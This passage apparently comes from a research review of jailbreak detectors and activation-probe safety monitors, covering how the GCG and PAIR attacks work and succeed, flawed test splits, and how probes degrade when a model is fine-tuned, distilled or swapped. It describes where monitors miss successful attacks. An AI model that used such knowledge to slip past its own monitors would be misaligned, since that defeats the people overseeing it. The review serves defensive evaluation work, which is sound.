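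*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined 18,574 papers that evaluate language models in medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning. It measured how far the tested models were behind the best available model on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score and puts GPT-5 at 150. The median paper's models were 10.45 points behind, and the gap was growing by about 4 points a year. The size of the gap is uncertain because most papers don't state when they ran their tests, so Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate the dates. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with a score on the index, the median gap was only 3.52 points.

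### Why researchers keep using them

Detectors that read activations or gradients need access to a model's weights, which companies don't give outsiders for their closed models. This explains why researchers use open models, but not why they use old ones.

Published attacks also help explain why researchers keep testing on older models. GCG, a well-known attack method, adds a string of characters to a harmful request and keeps altering the string until the model complies. Its standard setting tries 512 candidates in each of 500 rounds, or 256,000 queries for one request. In *JailbreakBench*, Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) published finished attack prompts so that others wouldn't have to repeat this work. They accepted prompts for any model but suggested that every submission include some for Vicuna and Llama-2, to allow direct comparison with earlier attacks. A researcher who picks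 a newer model loses both the ready-made prompts and the comparison.

Tehabsim and colleagues chose their four models because the MTK software supports them, and took their twelve sets of attacks from the same release. This let them confirm, prompt by prompt, that they had reproduced the original scores before they changed anything. But the release had faults. The prompts for one attack nearly all contained the same harmful request with different endings, so the researchers built a replacement set with 850 distinct requests. They kept a quirk in the Mistral setup, which compares each prompt's activations with stored examples from a neighbouring layer.

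Limited computing power is also a factor. *Do Internal Layers of LLMs Reveal Patterns for Jailbreak Detection?* (2025) gives it as the reason for testing only 240 prompts on GPT-J and 400 on Mamba-2. But it can't fully explain why researchers test older models. Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, tested detectors mainly on Llama-3.1-8B but graded its answers with Qwen3-14B, a larger model from 2025, so they could evidently run a newer model. Gringras and Salahshoor, who looked at far more papers, say they don't know why researchers chose the models they did.

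Results from old models can still be useful. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) argues that a study's age matters only if its conclusion implies something about present systems. A 500-day-old study can remain the best source on what it measured. Even a 20-day-old benchmark can mislead if its conclusion is about "AI" in general. By this standard, a detector's score on Llama-2 is sound evidence about Llama-2. It may also reveal a mechanism that newer models share, but researchers still have to check whether they do.

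### Shuffled prompts and half-harmful test sets

*Do Internal Layers of LLMs Reveal Patterns for Jailbreak Detection?* uses five-fold cross-validation, the same kind of random split that gave malware detectors their high scores. *JBShield* also splits its data at random. It collects 32,600 jailbreaks by running nine kinds of attack, mostly against each of the five models in turn. It then calibrates the detector on a few of these prompts and tests it on the rest, so the detector has already had examples of every attack in the test.

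It is hard to tell from such a test how much this helps, but one result suggests it can matter. PAIR is an attack in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request. On PAIR prompts for Mistral-7B, JBShield had an F1 of 0.18 with ten calibration prompts of each kind and 0.84 with twenty. A detector this sensitive to its examples could do badly on an attack method it has no examples of.

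Zhang and colleagues avoid the problem by giving MTK no jailbreaks to learn from. But some of its stored malicious examples come from AdvBench, a list of 520 harmful requests, and the test jailbreaks are disguised versions of AdvBench requests. MTK may therefore have an advantage on AdvBench's topics that it wouldn't have on others, even though the paper describes the stored examples and test prompts as coming from different datasets.

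A text guard can have the same faults even though it doesn't depend on an old model. Qiu and Li (2026), in *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*, built a guard that turns each text into a vector and compares it with typical harmful and harmless examples. For two of their four datasets, they merged the official training and test parts, drew 60,000 items and split them again, which removed any separation the datasets' makers had put between the parts. A third dataset contains several versions of each request, and they sensibly kept these together in the same part. They also ran twelve tests in which they trained the guard on one dataset and tested it on another.

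Between 52% and 63% of the items in Qiu and Li's test sets are harmful, and Zhang and colleagues use equal numbers of jailbreaks and harmless prompts. As in malware tests, these high proportions of harmful items inflate precision and F1 but not TPR, FPR or AUROC. If a detector had a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5%, about 95% of its alarms would be correct on a balanced test set, but fewer than 2% would be correct if only one prompt in a thousand were harmful.

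### Claims about models that nobody tested

In *Chasing Shadows* (2025), Evertz, Risse and colleagues looked for such faults in security research involving language models. Two of them, Daniel Arp and Erwin Quiring, had also worked on the list of ten pitfalls in machine learning for security. The team collected all 72 relevant papers from eight leading security and software engineering conferences in 2023 and 2024. Two people independently checked each paper for nine pitfalls, which range from poisoned training data to inputs too long for the model to read in full.

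Every paper had at least one pitfall. The most common was model ambiguity, which means not identifying the model precisely enough for others to use the same one. It affected 53 papers throughout and 9 in part, and none of them mentioned it.

The surrogate fallacy applies most directly to detectors. Researchers commit it when they test some models and draw conclusions about others, often larger ones, or about language models in general. Evertz and colleagues found it in 34 papers, or 47% of those they reviewed. It affected the whole paper in 14 cases and part of the paper in 19, and it was likely present in one. Only five of the 34 papers discussed the problem.

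These aren't rates for jailbreak detectors. About half of the 72 papers study the security of language models, and the rest use the models for other work, such as finding bugs in software. The team also chose not to say which papers have which pitfall.

To see whether the choice of model changes results, Evertz and colleagues gave models a secret key with instructions not to reveal it. They made 1,000 attempts to extract the key from each version of each model, using 16 kinds of attack. Two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, released about two months apart, revealed the key in 4.6% and 16.1% of attempts. The three versions of GPT-4o were more consistent, revealing it in 0.1% to 1.0% of attempts.

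For open models, the team compared copies with different degrees of quantization from two sources, Ollama and TheBloke. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded:

| Model and source | 2-bit | 4-bit | 8-bit | Not quantized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B, Ollama | 69.5% | 15.5% | 14.3% | 18.2% |
| CodeLlama-7B, TheBloke | 67.4% | 58.2% | 63.3% | 19.4% |
| Llama-2-7B, Ollama | 1.6% | 4.0% | 5.7% | 6.1% |
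| Llama-2-7B, TheBloke | 13.9% | 29.6% | 6.6% | 11.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Ollama | 32.3% | 16.9% | 10.0% | 21.2% |

Evertz and colleagues conclude that heavily compressed models seem more vulnerable. This is true of CodeLlama and Llama-3.1, but the 2-bit Llama-2 from Ollama was the hardest version of that model to attack, though a badly degraded model may also be unable to repeat a key correctly. Two 4-bit copies of Llama-2-7B from different sources leaked the key in 4.0% and 29.6% of attempts, so a model's name and number of bits don't determine how well it resists attacks.

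Keeping a key secret is different from refusing to help with a crime, and this experiment didn't include a detector. In another experiment, Evertz and colleagues used a language model as the detector. They repeated a published method that asks GPT-4 a series of questions to decide whether a tweet is hateful. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 caught 82% of the hateful tweets. A preview version from January 2024 caught 41%, although precision rose from 87% to 96%. The newer version applied a stricter definition of hate. A text guard that runs on another company's model can therefore start behaving differently even if its own instructions stay the same.

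### How far the comparison with malware goes

The two fields match up roughly as follows:

| Malware detection | Jailbreak detection |
|---|---|
| An app | A prompt |
| A malware family | An attack family, whose members come from one method |
| A new version of the operating system | A new version of the language model |
| The ratio of harmless apps to malware | The amount and kind of harmless traffic |

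*TIF* (2025) attributes the natural drift of Android malware to new families and to changes within old ones. Jailbreaks also come in groups of near relatives, and new methods keep appearing, so a random split overstates the performance of both kinds of detector for the same reason. But many jailbreak methods are published programs that anyone can run against a new model, while malware researchers have to wait for criminals to write next year's malware. Some methods take few queries to rerun. In Chao and colleagues' tests, PAIR used an average of 34 queries per request on Vicuna and 88 on Llama-2. However, rerunning published methods only yields new examples of known attacks.

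Operating systems and language models match much less closely. *MaMaDroid* (2017) gives the example of an Android release that added a package of functions for monitoring system resources. If malicious apps start to use the package more than harmless ones do, a detector built before that release needs retraining. But the update doesn't alter existing apps. DREBIN reads the app's own files, so unless it is retrained, it will always give an app from 2014 the same score.

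A model update, by contrast, can change an activation probe's scores for every old prompt, including attacks the probe used to catch. This makes the problem worse for probes than for malware detectors. A text guard that reads only prompts, like DREBIN, still gives old inputs the same scores.

However, the developer chooses when to update the model, whereas malware changes without notice. Before the release, the developer can run the old test prompts through the new model, compare the probe's scores, and catch a failure on those prompts before it affects users. This is easier than any check available to malware researchers, because the prompts are already labeled, and a request for a bomb recipe remains harmful whichever model receives it.

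Not everyone who runs a detector has this advantage. Evertz and colleagues note that companies often update hosted models without changing their names, so a customer whose text guard runs on such a model may not know that it needs retesting. Retesting on old prompts also can't show how the detector will handle new attacks or new uses.

Harmless chat traffic is harder to imitate in a test than harmless apps are. Pendlebury and colleagues could estimate the share of Android apps that are malware from industry data, Google's security reports and a public collection of apps. Most chat logs are private, so Tehabsim and colleagues use ToxicChat and WildChat, two public collections of real users' prompts, as substitutes for a deployed model's traffic. It is unknown how well these prompts represent any particular company's users.

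The comparison with malware is weakest on what counts as a successful attack. Chao and colleagues found that a popular handwritten jailbreak worked for 90% of harmful requests on Vicuna and for none on Llama-2, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. They suspect that OpenAI had patched its models against it. GCG succeeded in 80% of cases on Vicuna and 3% on Llama-2. Another attack, which combines a carefully written template with random search, succeeded in 89% of cases on Vicuna and 90% on Llama-2.

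Luo and colleagues wrapped 100 harmful requests in jailbreak templates and sent the same prompts to three models. Llama gave harmful answers to 27% of them, Mistral to 70% and Qwen to 10%. They then tested a detector that computes a harmfulness score from Llama's internal attention patterns, using a threshold meant to wrongly flag 5% of harmless prompts. The detector blocked 31 of the 73 wrapped prompts that would have failed on Llama anyway, but only 4 of the 27 that worked. A randomly chosen successful attack scores higher than a randomly chosen failed one only 22% of the time.

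One possible explanation is that the disguises that work best on Llama make a request look harmless inside the model, which would mislead both it and the detector. Luo and colleagues treat a similar explanation as a hypothesis. The numbers are small and depend on a language model's judgement of which answers were harmful. A second judge counted only 14 successes, all among the same 27, but the 22% figure didn't change.

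This makes old attack sets riskier to rely on than old malware. Suppose a detector catches 90% of the GCG prompts made for Vicuna in 2023. If nearly all of those prompts fail on a newer model, the detector is mostly catching attacks that the model would have refused anyway. It could miss every prompt that works and still score 90%. Failed attempts also matter to an operator who wants to find and ban attackers. But an operator who wants to prevent harmful answers needs attacks that succeed on the current model, and has to collect them again after each update.

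The harm from a missed jailbreak also depends on the model. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its benchmark performance when jailbroken, while the stronger Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7%. If a detector had the same TPR on both models, the jailbreaks it missed would therefore give attackers more capable help on Opus, so a miss rate that an operator accepted for an older model may be too high for its successor.

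## What happens to an activation probe when its model is fine-tuned, compressed or distilled?

Compression usually does little harm to a probe, according to researchers who have run the same test prompts through open models before and after an update. They disagree about the effect of further training. After Duan lightly fine-tuned two chat models, the AUC of frozen probes fell by 0.05 or more in over 40% of cases. Tsatsos moved frozen probes from base models to successors that had undergone much heavier training, and the probes' AUC hardly changed.

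### Twelve updates to two chat models

Duan trained probes for four tasks. The first is separating harmful prompts from harmless ones. The second is recognising high-stakes situations, using synthetic prompts that come in low-stakes and high-stakes versions on the same topics. The third, privacy, is detecting concrete personal details in otherwise similar text. The fourth, "refusal-compliance", uses XSTest, a set of 450 prompts in which safe and unsafe requests share alarming words, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?"

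Each probe's input is the activation vector at the last token of a prompt in the model's chat format. Duan trained separate probes at six layers and on five random subsets of the training data. Each update to a model gives 120 results, or cells. Five of the twelve updates quantize the model, each by a different method. The other seven fine-tune it: three LoRA adapters (for following instructions, refusing harmful requests and removing personal details), the same three merged into the weights, and a QLoRA adapter for refusals. Three of the quantization methods were available only for Qwen, so there are 2,520 cells in total.

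Before the full run, Duan fixed two marks for failure, a fall in AUC of at least 0.05 and a final AUC below 0.70.

| Update | Cells | Median change in AUC | Fell by 0.05 or more | Ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit and 4-bit quantization | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Weight-only quantization (GPTQ, AWQ) | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantization of weights and activations | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
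| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Of the 840 quantization cells, 16 (1.9%) fell by 0.05 or more. At any threshold from 0.03 to 0.07, the share of cells that fell that far was below 7% for quantization and above 35% for every kind of fine-tuning. Merging an adapter made no difference, as expected.

Some of the gap between LoRA's 43% and QLoRA's 54% may come from the training data rather than the quantized base. The only QLoRA adapter was the one for refusals, while the LoRA figure averages over three kinds of training. Refusal training was also the main cause of damage to the harmful-prompt probes.

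The number of cells also makes the percentages look more precise than they are, because all 1,680 fine-tuning cells come from eight adapters, four for each model. When Duan retrained the refusal adapter with different random seeds, the median change in AUC varied by up to 0.024, which is large compared with a median fall of 0.037.

The tasks differed at least as much as the updates:

| Task | Median AUC before | Median change in AUC | Fell by 0.05 or more | Median change in TPR at 1% FPR |
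|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | 0.946 | −0.024 | 35.9% | −10.0 points |
| High stakes | 0.983 | −0.014 | 21.0% | −11.7 points |
| Privacy | 0.848 | −0.089 | 57.1% | −6.7 points |
| Refusal-compliance | 0.993 | −0.005 | 7.9% | −3.3 points |

These figures include the quantization cells, a third of the total, which almost never failed. Without them, the harmful-prompt probes fell by 0.05 or more in 50% to 54% of cells and the privacy probes in 82% to 86%. (The ranges allow for the 16 quantization failures belonging to any task.)

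The last column matters most to an operator who tolerates few false alarms. For harmful prompts, a median fall of 0.024 in AUC came with a loss of ten points in TPR. These TPR figures are rough, because each test set had at most about 150 harmless prompts, so an FPR of 1% allows a single false alarm. They were also calculated with a threshold that gives a 1% FPR on the updated model, so they leave out any damage from keeping the old threshold.

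Duan suggests that privacy probes are fragile because they depend on fine details of the text, which training shifts more easily than a broad property such as harmfulness. Another possible reason is that two of the seven fine-tuning updates trained the models on the kind of text these probes classify. But such training doesn't always make a probe fail, since training the models to refuse barely affected the refusal-compliance probes.

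Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, ran a similar test with XSTest on two sizes of Qwen2.5. Fine-tuning on only 256 or 512 examples of refusals lowered the AUC of ordinary probes by an average of 0.080 to 0.098 on the 3-billion-parameter model and 0.048 to 0.081 on the 7-billion one. Quantization lowered AUC by less than 0.005 on the larger model but by 0.023 to 0.036 on the smaller, mostly because of one layer.

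### Has the signal moved or disappeared?

If fine-tuning had erased the difference between harmful and harmless prompts inside the model, no new probe could find it. Duan trained new probes on the updated activations in 42 cells, and they recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC. The updated models evidently still represented the two classes differently, but along a direction that the old weights no longer matched. (The old probe can often be made to work again even without new labels.)

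This evidence is limited because the 42 cells are a small part of the benchmark, and a new probe may reach the old AUC by using a different cue. Some changes to a model also do more than move the signal. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) compared 14 model configurations, including some whose safety training had been deliberately undone. It found that some modifications collapsed or rotated the separation between harmful and benign content, while others left it intact. An operator who adopts someone else's fine-tuned model therefore can't assume that retraining the probe will make it work again.

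### Successors of four base models

Tsatsos trained probes on four base models, using XSTest prompts without any chat format, and applied them unchanged to two successors of each model, a version distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and the developer's own chat model. For every test, Tsatsos held out a whole type of safe prompt and its unsafe counterpart, so a probe couldn't score well just by training on near-identical questions.

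The study also measured how far each model's safety direction had rotated. The safety direction points from the average activation for safe prompts to the average for unsafe ones.

| Base model | Old probe on the base | Successor | Old probe on successor | Successor's own probe | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | Distilled | 0.875 | 0.881 | 34.9° |
| | | Chat | 0.872 | 0.899 | 33.6° |
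| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | Distilled | 0.897 | 0.930 | 35.1° |
| | | Chat | 0.925 | 0.948 | 24.2° |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | Distilled | 0.903 | 0.923 | 31.2° |
| | | Chat | 0.926 | 0.951 | 17.4° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | Distilled | 0.942 | 0.958 | 30.5° |
| | | Chat | 0.938 | 0.948 | 17.1° |

The old probe's AUC changed by between −0.011 and +0.027, and the size of the rotation didn't predict the change. On prompts from a second benchmark, OR-Bench, the changes ranged from −0.015 to +0.053. With only 450 training prompts, the results are uncertain, and the 95% interval for the distilled Qwen2.5-Math-7B extends to −0.045. Still, with eight successors and two test sets, a loss like Duan's would probably have shown up somewhere.

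On every successor, however, a new probe trained on that model did better than the old one, by 0.006 to 0.033. The old probe's performance seemed stable relative to the base model partly because unsafe and safe prompts were easier to separate in the successors, which hid this loss.

Distillation rotated the safety direction about as far as it rotated most of the 38 other directions Tsatsos tested. Tsatsos built those directions in the same way, but from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt begins with "How".

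Some training barely changes a model's activations. In a preliminary run, Tsatsos tried versions of the base models trained only by reinforcement learning, where a model learns from scores for its own answers. Their activations were almost identical to the base models' (a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998), and probe AUC changed by at most 0.002. Tsatsos left these models out because they had changed too little to test whether a probe still works after its model changes.

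### Probes shared among siblings

In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) made six LoRA fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, each trained on one kind of bad example, such as insecure code or risky financial advice. Models trained like this often start giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. For each fine-tune, the team trained a probe to distinguish the model's harmful answers from its harmless ones, then tested it on the other five.

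All 30 pairings did better than chance, and the middle layers gave the best results. Among the three models trained on bad financial, medical and sports advice, the harm directions had cosines of 0.65 to 0.81, or angles of roughly 36 to 50 degrees. So a probe trained on one fine-tune can work on another even when their harm directions differ by more than Tsatsos found.

But doing better than chance is a low bar for a safety detector. All six models answered the same 350 questions, so a probe may partly have detected which questions tend to draw harmful answers. An operator who leaves a probe unchanged after an update is also transferring it from the parent model to a fine-tune, and Weckauff and colleagues didn't test that.

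### What a rotation costs

A simple model largely explains why a direction can turn by 35 degrees and leave a probe almost as good as before.

Suppose that a probe's scores for safe and for unsafe prompts follow two bell curves with the same standard deviation σ, and that the means are d′σ apart. The number d′ is the separation between the classes in units of their spread. Now pick one prompt from each class at random and subtract the safe score from the unsafe one. The difference also follows a bell curve. Its mean is d′σ and, because the two variances add up, its standard deviation is √2σ. AUC is the probability that this difference is positive:

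AUC = Φ(d′/√2),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. Solving for the separation gives

d′ = √2 × Φ⁻¹(AUC).

Next, picture the activations of the two classes as round clouds with spread σ in every direction and centres a distance D apart. If the probe's weights point straight from one centre to the other, the separation of its scores is D/σ. Suppose an update turns the line between the centres by an angle θ while the weights stay where they were. Along the old weights, the centres are now only D cos θ apart. The spread along the weights is still σ, since the clouds are round. The old probe therefore keeps a share cos θ of the separation, and

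AUC of the old probe = Φ(cos θ × Φ⁻¹(AUC of the successor's own probe)).

The distilled Llama-3.1-8B's own probe has an AUC of 0.930, which corresponds to a d′ of √2 × Φ⁻¹(0.930) = 2.09. The safety direction turned by 35.1 degrees, so the old probe should keep a separation of 2.09 × cos(35.1°) = 1.71. This predicts an AUC of Φ(1.71/√2), or about 0.89, and the measured value was 0.897. The AUC would be 0.77 after a turn of 60 degrees and would fall to chance (0.5) only at 90 degrees.

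Real activations don't form round clouds. If Δ is the vector between the class centres and Σ the covariance matrix that describes the spread within each class, a probe with weights w has the separation

d′ = (w · Δ) / √(wᵀΣw).

An update can change Δ in directions that don't affect the score. It can also make up for a rotation by pushing the centres further apart or reducing the spread along w. On the four distilled models, the old probes kept 98%, 88%, 92% and 95% of the separation, more than the 82% to 86% predicted from the angles. For the chat models, the prediction was sometimes too low and sometimes too high, so it's better to measure the AUC than to infer it from the angle.

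The formula also shows that probes starting near a perfect score are less likely to reach a fixed failure threshold, such as a 0.05 drop in AUC. If the classes stay equally far apart, a rotation of 35 degrees would lower the AUC of Duan's refusal-compliance probes by 0.015 from 0.993, that of the harmful-prompt probes by 0.040 from 0.946, and that of the privacy probes by 0.048 from 0.848. By the same rough conversion, Duan's median changes correspond to a loss of separation of 8% for the refusal-compliance probes, 12% for the harmful-prompt and high-stakes probes, and 31% for the privacy probes. Privacy is still by far the most fragile task, but refusal-compliance looks much less exceptional than its 8% failure rate suggests, because its probes started very close to a perfect score.

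### A simulated collapse to chance

*I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports a much worse failure, in which simulated drift reduced a classifier's AUC from 0.85 to 0.50. The abstract describes the drift as about one degree, but it was much larger. If ordinary updates caused the same drop, nobody could leave a probe unchanged for even one release.

Sahoo and colleagues recorded a language model's last-token activations for 10,000 comments from news sites, half of them toxic. They scaled every vector to length 1 and trained a linear classifier. They then altered the test vectors artificially, rather than updating the model, and scaled them to length 1 again.

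In the main version, they added an independent random number with standard deviation 0.02 to each of the 896 coordinates. The noise vector's length is therefore about 0.02 × √896, or 0.60. Random noise in so many dimensions is nearly perpendicular to the original vector, so the angle is the arctangent of 0.60, which is 31 degrees. At a standard deviation of 0.028, where the reported AUC is 0.4975, the angle is 40 degrees. One degree would be right if the whole noise vector had length 0.02.

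The noise is also a poor imitation of an update because it differs for every prompt. A new model processes all prompts with the same new weights, so prompts that were close together will mostly move together, but independent noise scatters them. In the last formula, the noise increases the spread Σ as well as turning Δ. Retraining can't remove this noise, whereas Duan's retrained probes recovered nearly all the lost performance. Sahoo and colleagues warn that their method may not reflect the drift of real updates.

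Even noise this strong doesn't obviously explain a fall to chance. The paper's estimate puts the squared signal at 2.79 times the variance of the noise. If the classifier's scores follow a bell curve, such noise should reduce an AUC of 0.85 to about 0.80. A classifier with large weights in directions where the activations hardly vary would lose more, so a fall to chance is possible, but the estimate doesn't account for it.

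The result for "directional drift" is even stranger. Sahoo and colleagues add the same small vector, σv, to every prompt's activations. Before rescaling, this changes every score by the same amount, σ(w · v), so the AUC stays the same. Rescaling changes the order of the scores only slightly, because with σ at 0.1 the scaling factors typically differ by less than 1% between prompts. Yet the paper reports an AUC of roughly 0.46 to 0.52 for every kind of drift at its maximum.

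The published equations don't explain this. Possible causes include the program drawing a new direction for each prompt or calculating AUC from yes-or-no decisions. In the second case, a large enough constant shift would put all the scores on the same side of the threshold, so every decision would be identical and the AUC would be 0.5 even if the ranking were intact. The code is public, so someone could check. Until then, the directional result isn't evidence that a uniform shift destroys a probe's ranking.

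The classifier's average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73 while its accuracy fell to 51.7%. This finding probably does carry over to real failures. A linear probe's confidence depends on how far a score is from the threshold, even if the score is on the wrong side, so high confidence is not evidence that a probe still works.

Comparisons between models of equal size suggest that instruction tuning makes the categories a probe looks for easier to separate. Tsatsos found a higher AUC for the successor's own probe in all eight cases. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) reports that probes for telling true statements from false ones made fewer errors on the tuned versions of the open model OLMo-3 than on its base, at both 7 and 32 billion parameters. *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (2024) found that safe and unsafe instructions form more distinct clusters in the chat versions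 of Llama-2 and Llama-3. Sahoo and colleagues also conclude that instruction tuning makes toxic and harmless text about 20% harder to separate, but they compared a base model with 0.6 billion parameters to an instruction-tuned model with 4 billion, so the difference could come from size or from anything else that distinguishes the two.

### Why Duan and Tsatsos disagree

This gain in separation may explain part of the disagreement, because Tsatsos started from base models and Duan from chat models. Without the gain, the rotation would have reduced the old probe's AUC in the distilled Llama-3.1-8B by 0.047, from 0.908 to about 0.86. That drop is close to Duan's threshold for failure. In a chat model that has already had safety training, another adapter may rotate the direction without making the classes easier to separate.

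A third study complicates this explanation. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, tested harmful-prompt probes on 16 public updates, which gave 18 cells because they tested two of the updates on a second dataset. About half the updates started from base models. Most of the others led from one chat model to another or from one stage of chat training to the next. No AUC changed by more than 0.0058, and no probe was stale by Duan's criteria. (The share of harmless prompts above the old threshold often changed a great deal, which is a separate problem.)

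The three studies differ in several ways at once:

| | Duan | Tsatsos | Shire and Kim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model before the update | Chat | Base | Base or chat |
| Update | Small adapters | Distillation, chat training | Public releases, training stages |
| Prompt format | Chat | Raw text | Raw text or chat |
| Activations read | Last token | Average of last 8 tokens | Average of the user's whole text |
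| Layer | Six fixed layers | Best one on the base model | Best one before the update |
| Change in AUC | Median −0.037 for LoRA | −0.011 to +0.027 | −0.0058 to +0.0050 |

The choice of task explains only some of the disagreement between studies. Tsatsos used XSTest, and the XSTest probes were also the most stable in Duan's benchmark, so the two disagree much less on the same prompts than their headline results suggest. But Bakker and Louizos found clear losses on XSTest, and Shire and Kim found no loss with prompts from WildGuardMix, the dataset used for Duan's harmful-prompt task.

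Layer choice explains less than one might expect. Duan's results include layers that a developer might never choose, whereas the other two studies picked the layer that worked best before the update. But when Tsatsos tried every layer with a simpler classifier, the worst loss was 0.030. Shire and Kim tested 156 combinations of layer and update in their first group, and the probe's score fell by at least 0.05 or ended below 0.70 in only two. The larger of these two losses was 0.106, and it grew to 0.157 when they let the probe use larger weights, so how a developer fits a probe also affects how well it works after an update.

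Duan's and Tsatsos's results look further apart than they are because they are summarized differently. Duan reports the share of cells past a failure threshold, while Tsatsos reports averages, which can hide local failures. With a fixed layer, the old probe on the distilled Llama model lost 0.019 AUC on average but 0.125 on prompts about historical events, which Duan's method would have counted as a failure. Comparing typical changes is fairer, and these differ by a few hundredths of AUC.

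The remaining candidate is the token position at which the probe reads the model's activations. The last token of a chat prompt usually belongs to the template and comes just before the model's answer. Fine-tuning changes how the model answers, so it may well change the activations there more than at the user's words. Averaging over many tokens would also reduce the effect of changes at only one position.

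Two results fit this idea. Duan also tested probes that read the model's response in 12 cells, and these lost 0.082 in AUC, compared with 0.030 for the probes that read the prompt. When Shire and Kim read the last position instead of the average, the AUC for one update fell by 0.048. But that update also changed the input from raw text to the chat format, and they reselected the layer, so the position may not have caused the fall.

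Shire and Kim came closest to repeating Duan's experiment, using their own LoRA adapters on Mistral-7B, a base model. The median loss was about 0.009, a quarter of Duan's. They consider the difference unexplained because the model, data, task and amount of training also differed. Nobody has yet tested the same adapters on the same model while changing only the tokens the probe reads. Until someone does, an operator whose probe reads the last token of a chat prompt has more reason to expect losses like Duan's than the stability Tsatsos found.

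## Does a detector built on one model family or size work on another?

An activation probe built on one model family usually won't work unchanged on another, but an engineer can often use the same method to build an equally good probe for the new family. A text guard can serve any model because it doesn't read activations. For a detector that does read them, the weights, the threshold and the recipe might each carry over to a new model. The recipe is the set of choices an engineer makes before fitting the weights: which layer and tokens to read, what to compute from them, and which labelled prompts to train on.

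When researchers report that a detector works on several models, they often mean only that the method works if the detector is rebuilt for each one. Zhang and colleagues, for example, tested MTK on four models, but a bank of activations recorded on Llama-2 is no use on Mistral.

### Why copied weights fail

The most obvious obstacle is that a probe can't run on activation vectors of a different length from those it was trained on. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, fitted harm probes to small models from four families, whose vectors have between 896 and 2,048 entries. Tokenizers also differ between families, so the last eight tokens of a prompt may cover different words in two models.

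Equal widths don't solve the problem, because the entries have no fixed meaning. Suppose you shuffle the 4,096 entries in a model's vectors and rearrange its weight matrices to match. The model still gives exactly the same answers, but a probe trained on the original now multiplies most of its weights by the wrong numbers. Two models trained separately have no reason to store the same information in the same entry, so copying a probe between them causes much the same mismatch. Successors of one base model start from shared weights, which helps explain why Tsatsos's probes still worked after distillation.

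In one test, probes copied between model families did worse than a simple baseline. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) trained probes to estimate which ethical frameworks a model is using at each step of its reasoning, then applied Llama's probe to Qwen and Qwen's to Llama. Even at the best-performing layer, the error (a measure of distance between the predicted and actual mix of frameworks) was 0.182 in both directions. Ignoring the activations and always predicting a model's usual mix gave lower errors of 0.159 and 0.165.

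### What perpendicular weights don't show

An angle near 90 degrees between two models' probe weights doesn't show that the models represent harm differently. The shuffled model represents harm exactly as the original does, but its probe has the same weights in a different order, so the two probes will usually be almost perpendicular. For two random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the average absolute cosine is √(2/(π × 4,096)), or about 0.012. If the probes have different numbers of weights, the cosine isn't defined.

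*Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (Mitra, 2026) does not count as evidence on this question, because Mitra added a note in November 2026 saying that errors in the evaluation code had left its experimental results unsupported. The paper had reported cosines below 0.02 between probes for Mistral, Llama, Qwen3 and Gemma-4, and an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.72 when chat-model probes ran on their own base models. Even if the cosines were correct, they would be weak evidence, because unrelated coordinate systems produce values that small whether or not the models represent harm alike.

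Two probes can detect harm well in the same model and still point in very different directions. For each of four chat models, Llorente-Saguer built two probes from the same layer. One used the largest value of each activation entry across the prompt's tokens, and the other used only the last token's activations. Their harm directions were 73 degrees apart on average. Both probes had a mean AUROC of 0.99 on the activations they were built for, and each scored at least 0.91 on the other's.

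The harm direction of Gemma-3-1B also turned by 73 degrees between the base model and the chat version. For round clouds, the formula in the previous section predicts that the base model's probe would have an AUROC of 0.72 on the chat model, but the probe scored 0.922. That is still poor for a safety detector, because at an FPR of 1% the base model's probe caught 17.5% of harmful prompts, while the chat model's own probe caught 75.1%.

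### Thresholds depend on scale

A detector's threshold only makes sense on the scale of the scores it was set for, and activation scales differ greatly between models. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured how much activations vary among texts of the same class. The average variance per entry was about 0.01 in Llama-3.1-8B and between 4,000 and 7,000 in Gemma-3-12B, so the typical standard deviation is 600 to 800 times larger in Gemma. A score that would be extreme on Llama could be too small to notice on Gemma.

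Engineers can rescale activations before fitting a probe, but they need the new model's activations to do so. Setting a new threshold is easier than refitting the probe's weights because it requires only harmless prompts.

### How far a recipe carries over

The best evidence that a method for fitting probes transfers between models comes from Llorente-Saguer, who used 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts to fit a new probe for each of 12 models. The models came from four families, each with a base version, a chat version and a version with refusals removed, and had 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters. AUROC ranged from 0.970 to 0.991, including on harmful prompts from two benchmarks not used for fitting. At an FPR of 1%, the probes caught between 71% and 89% of harmful prompts, so the worst probe missed more than twice as many as the best. This was an easy test because all the prompts were single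 English requests without jailbreak disguises.

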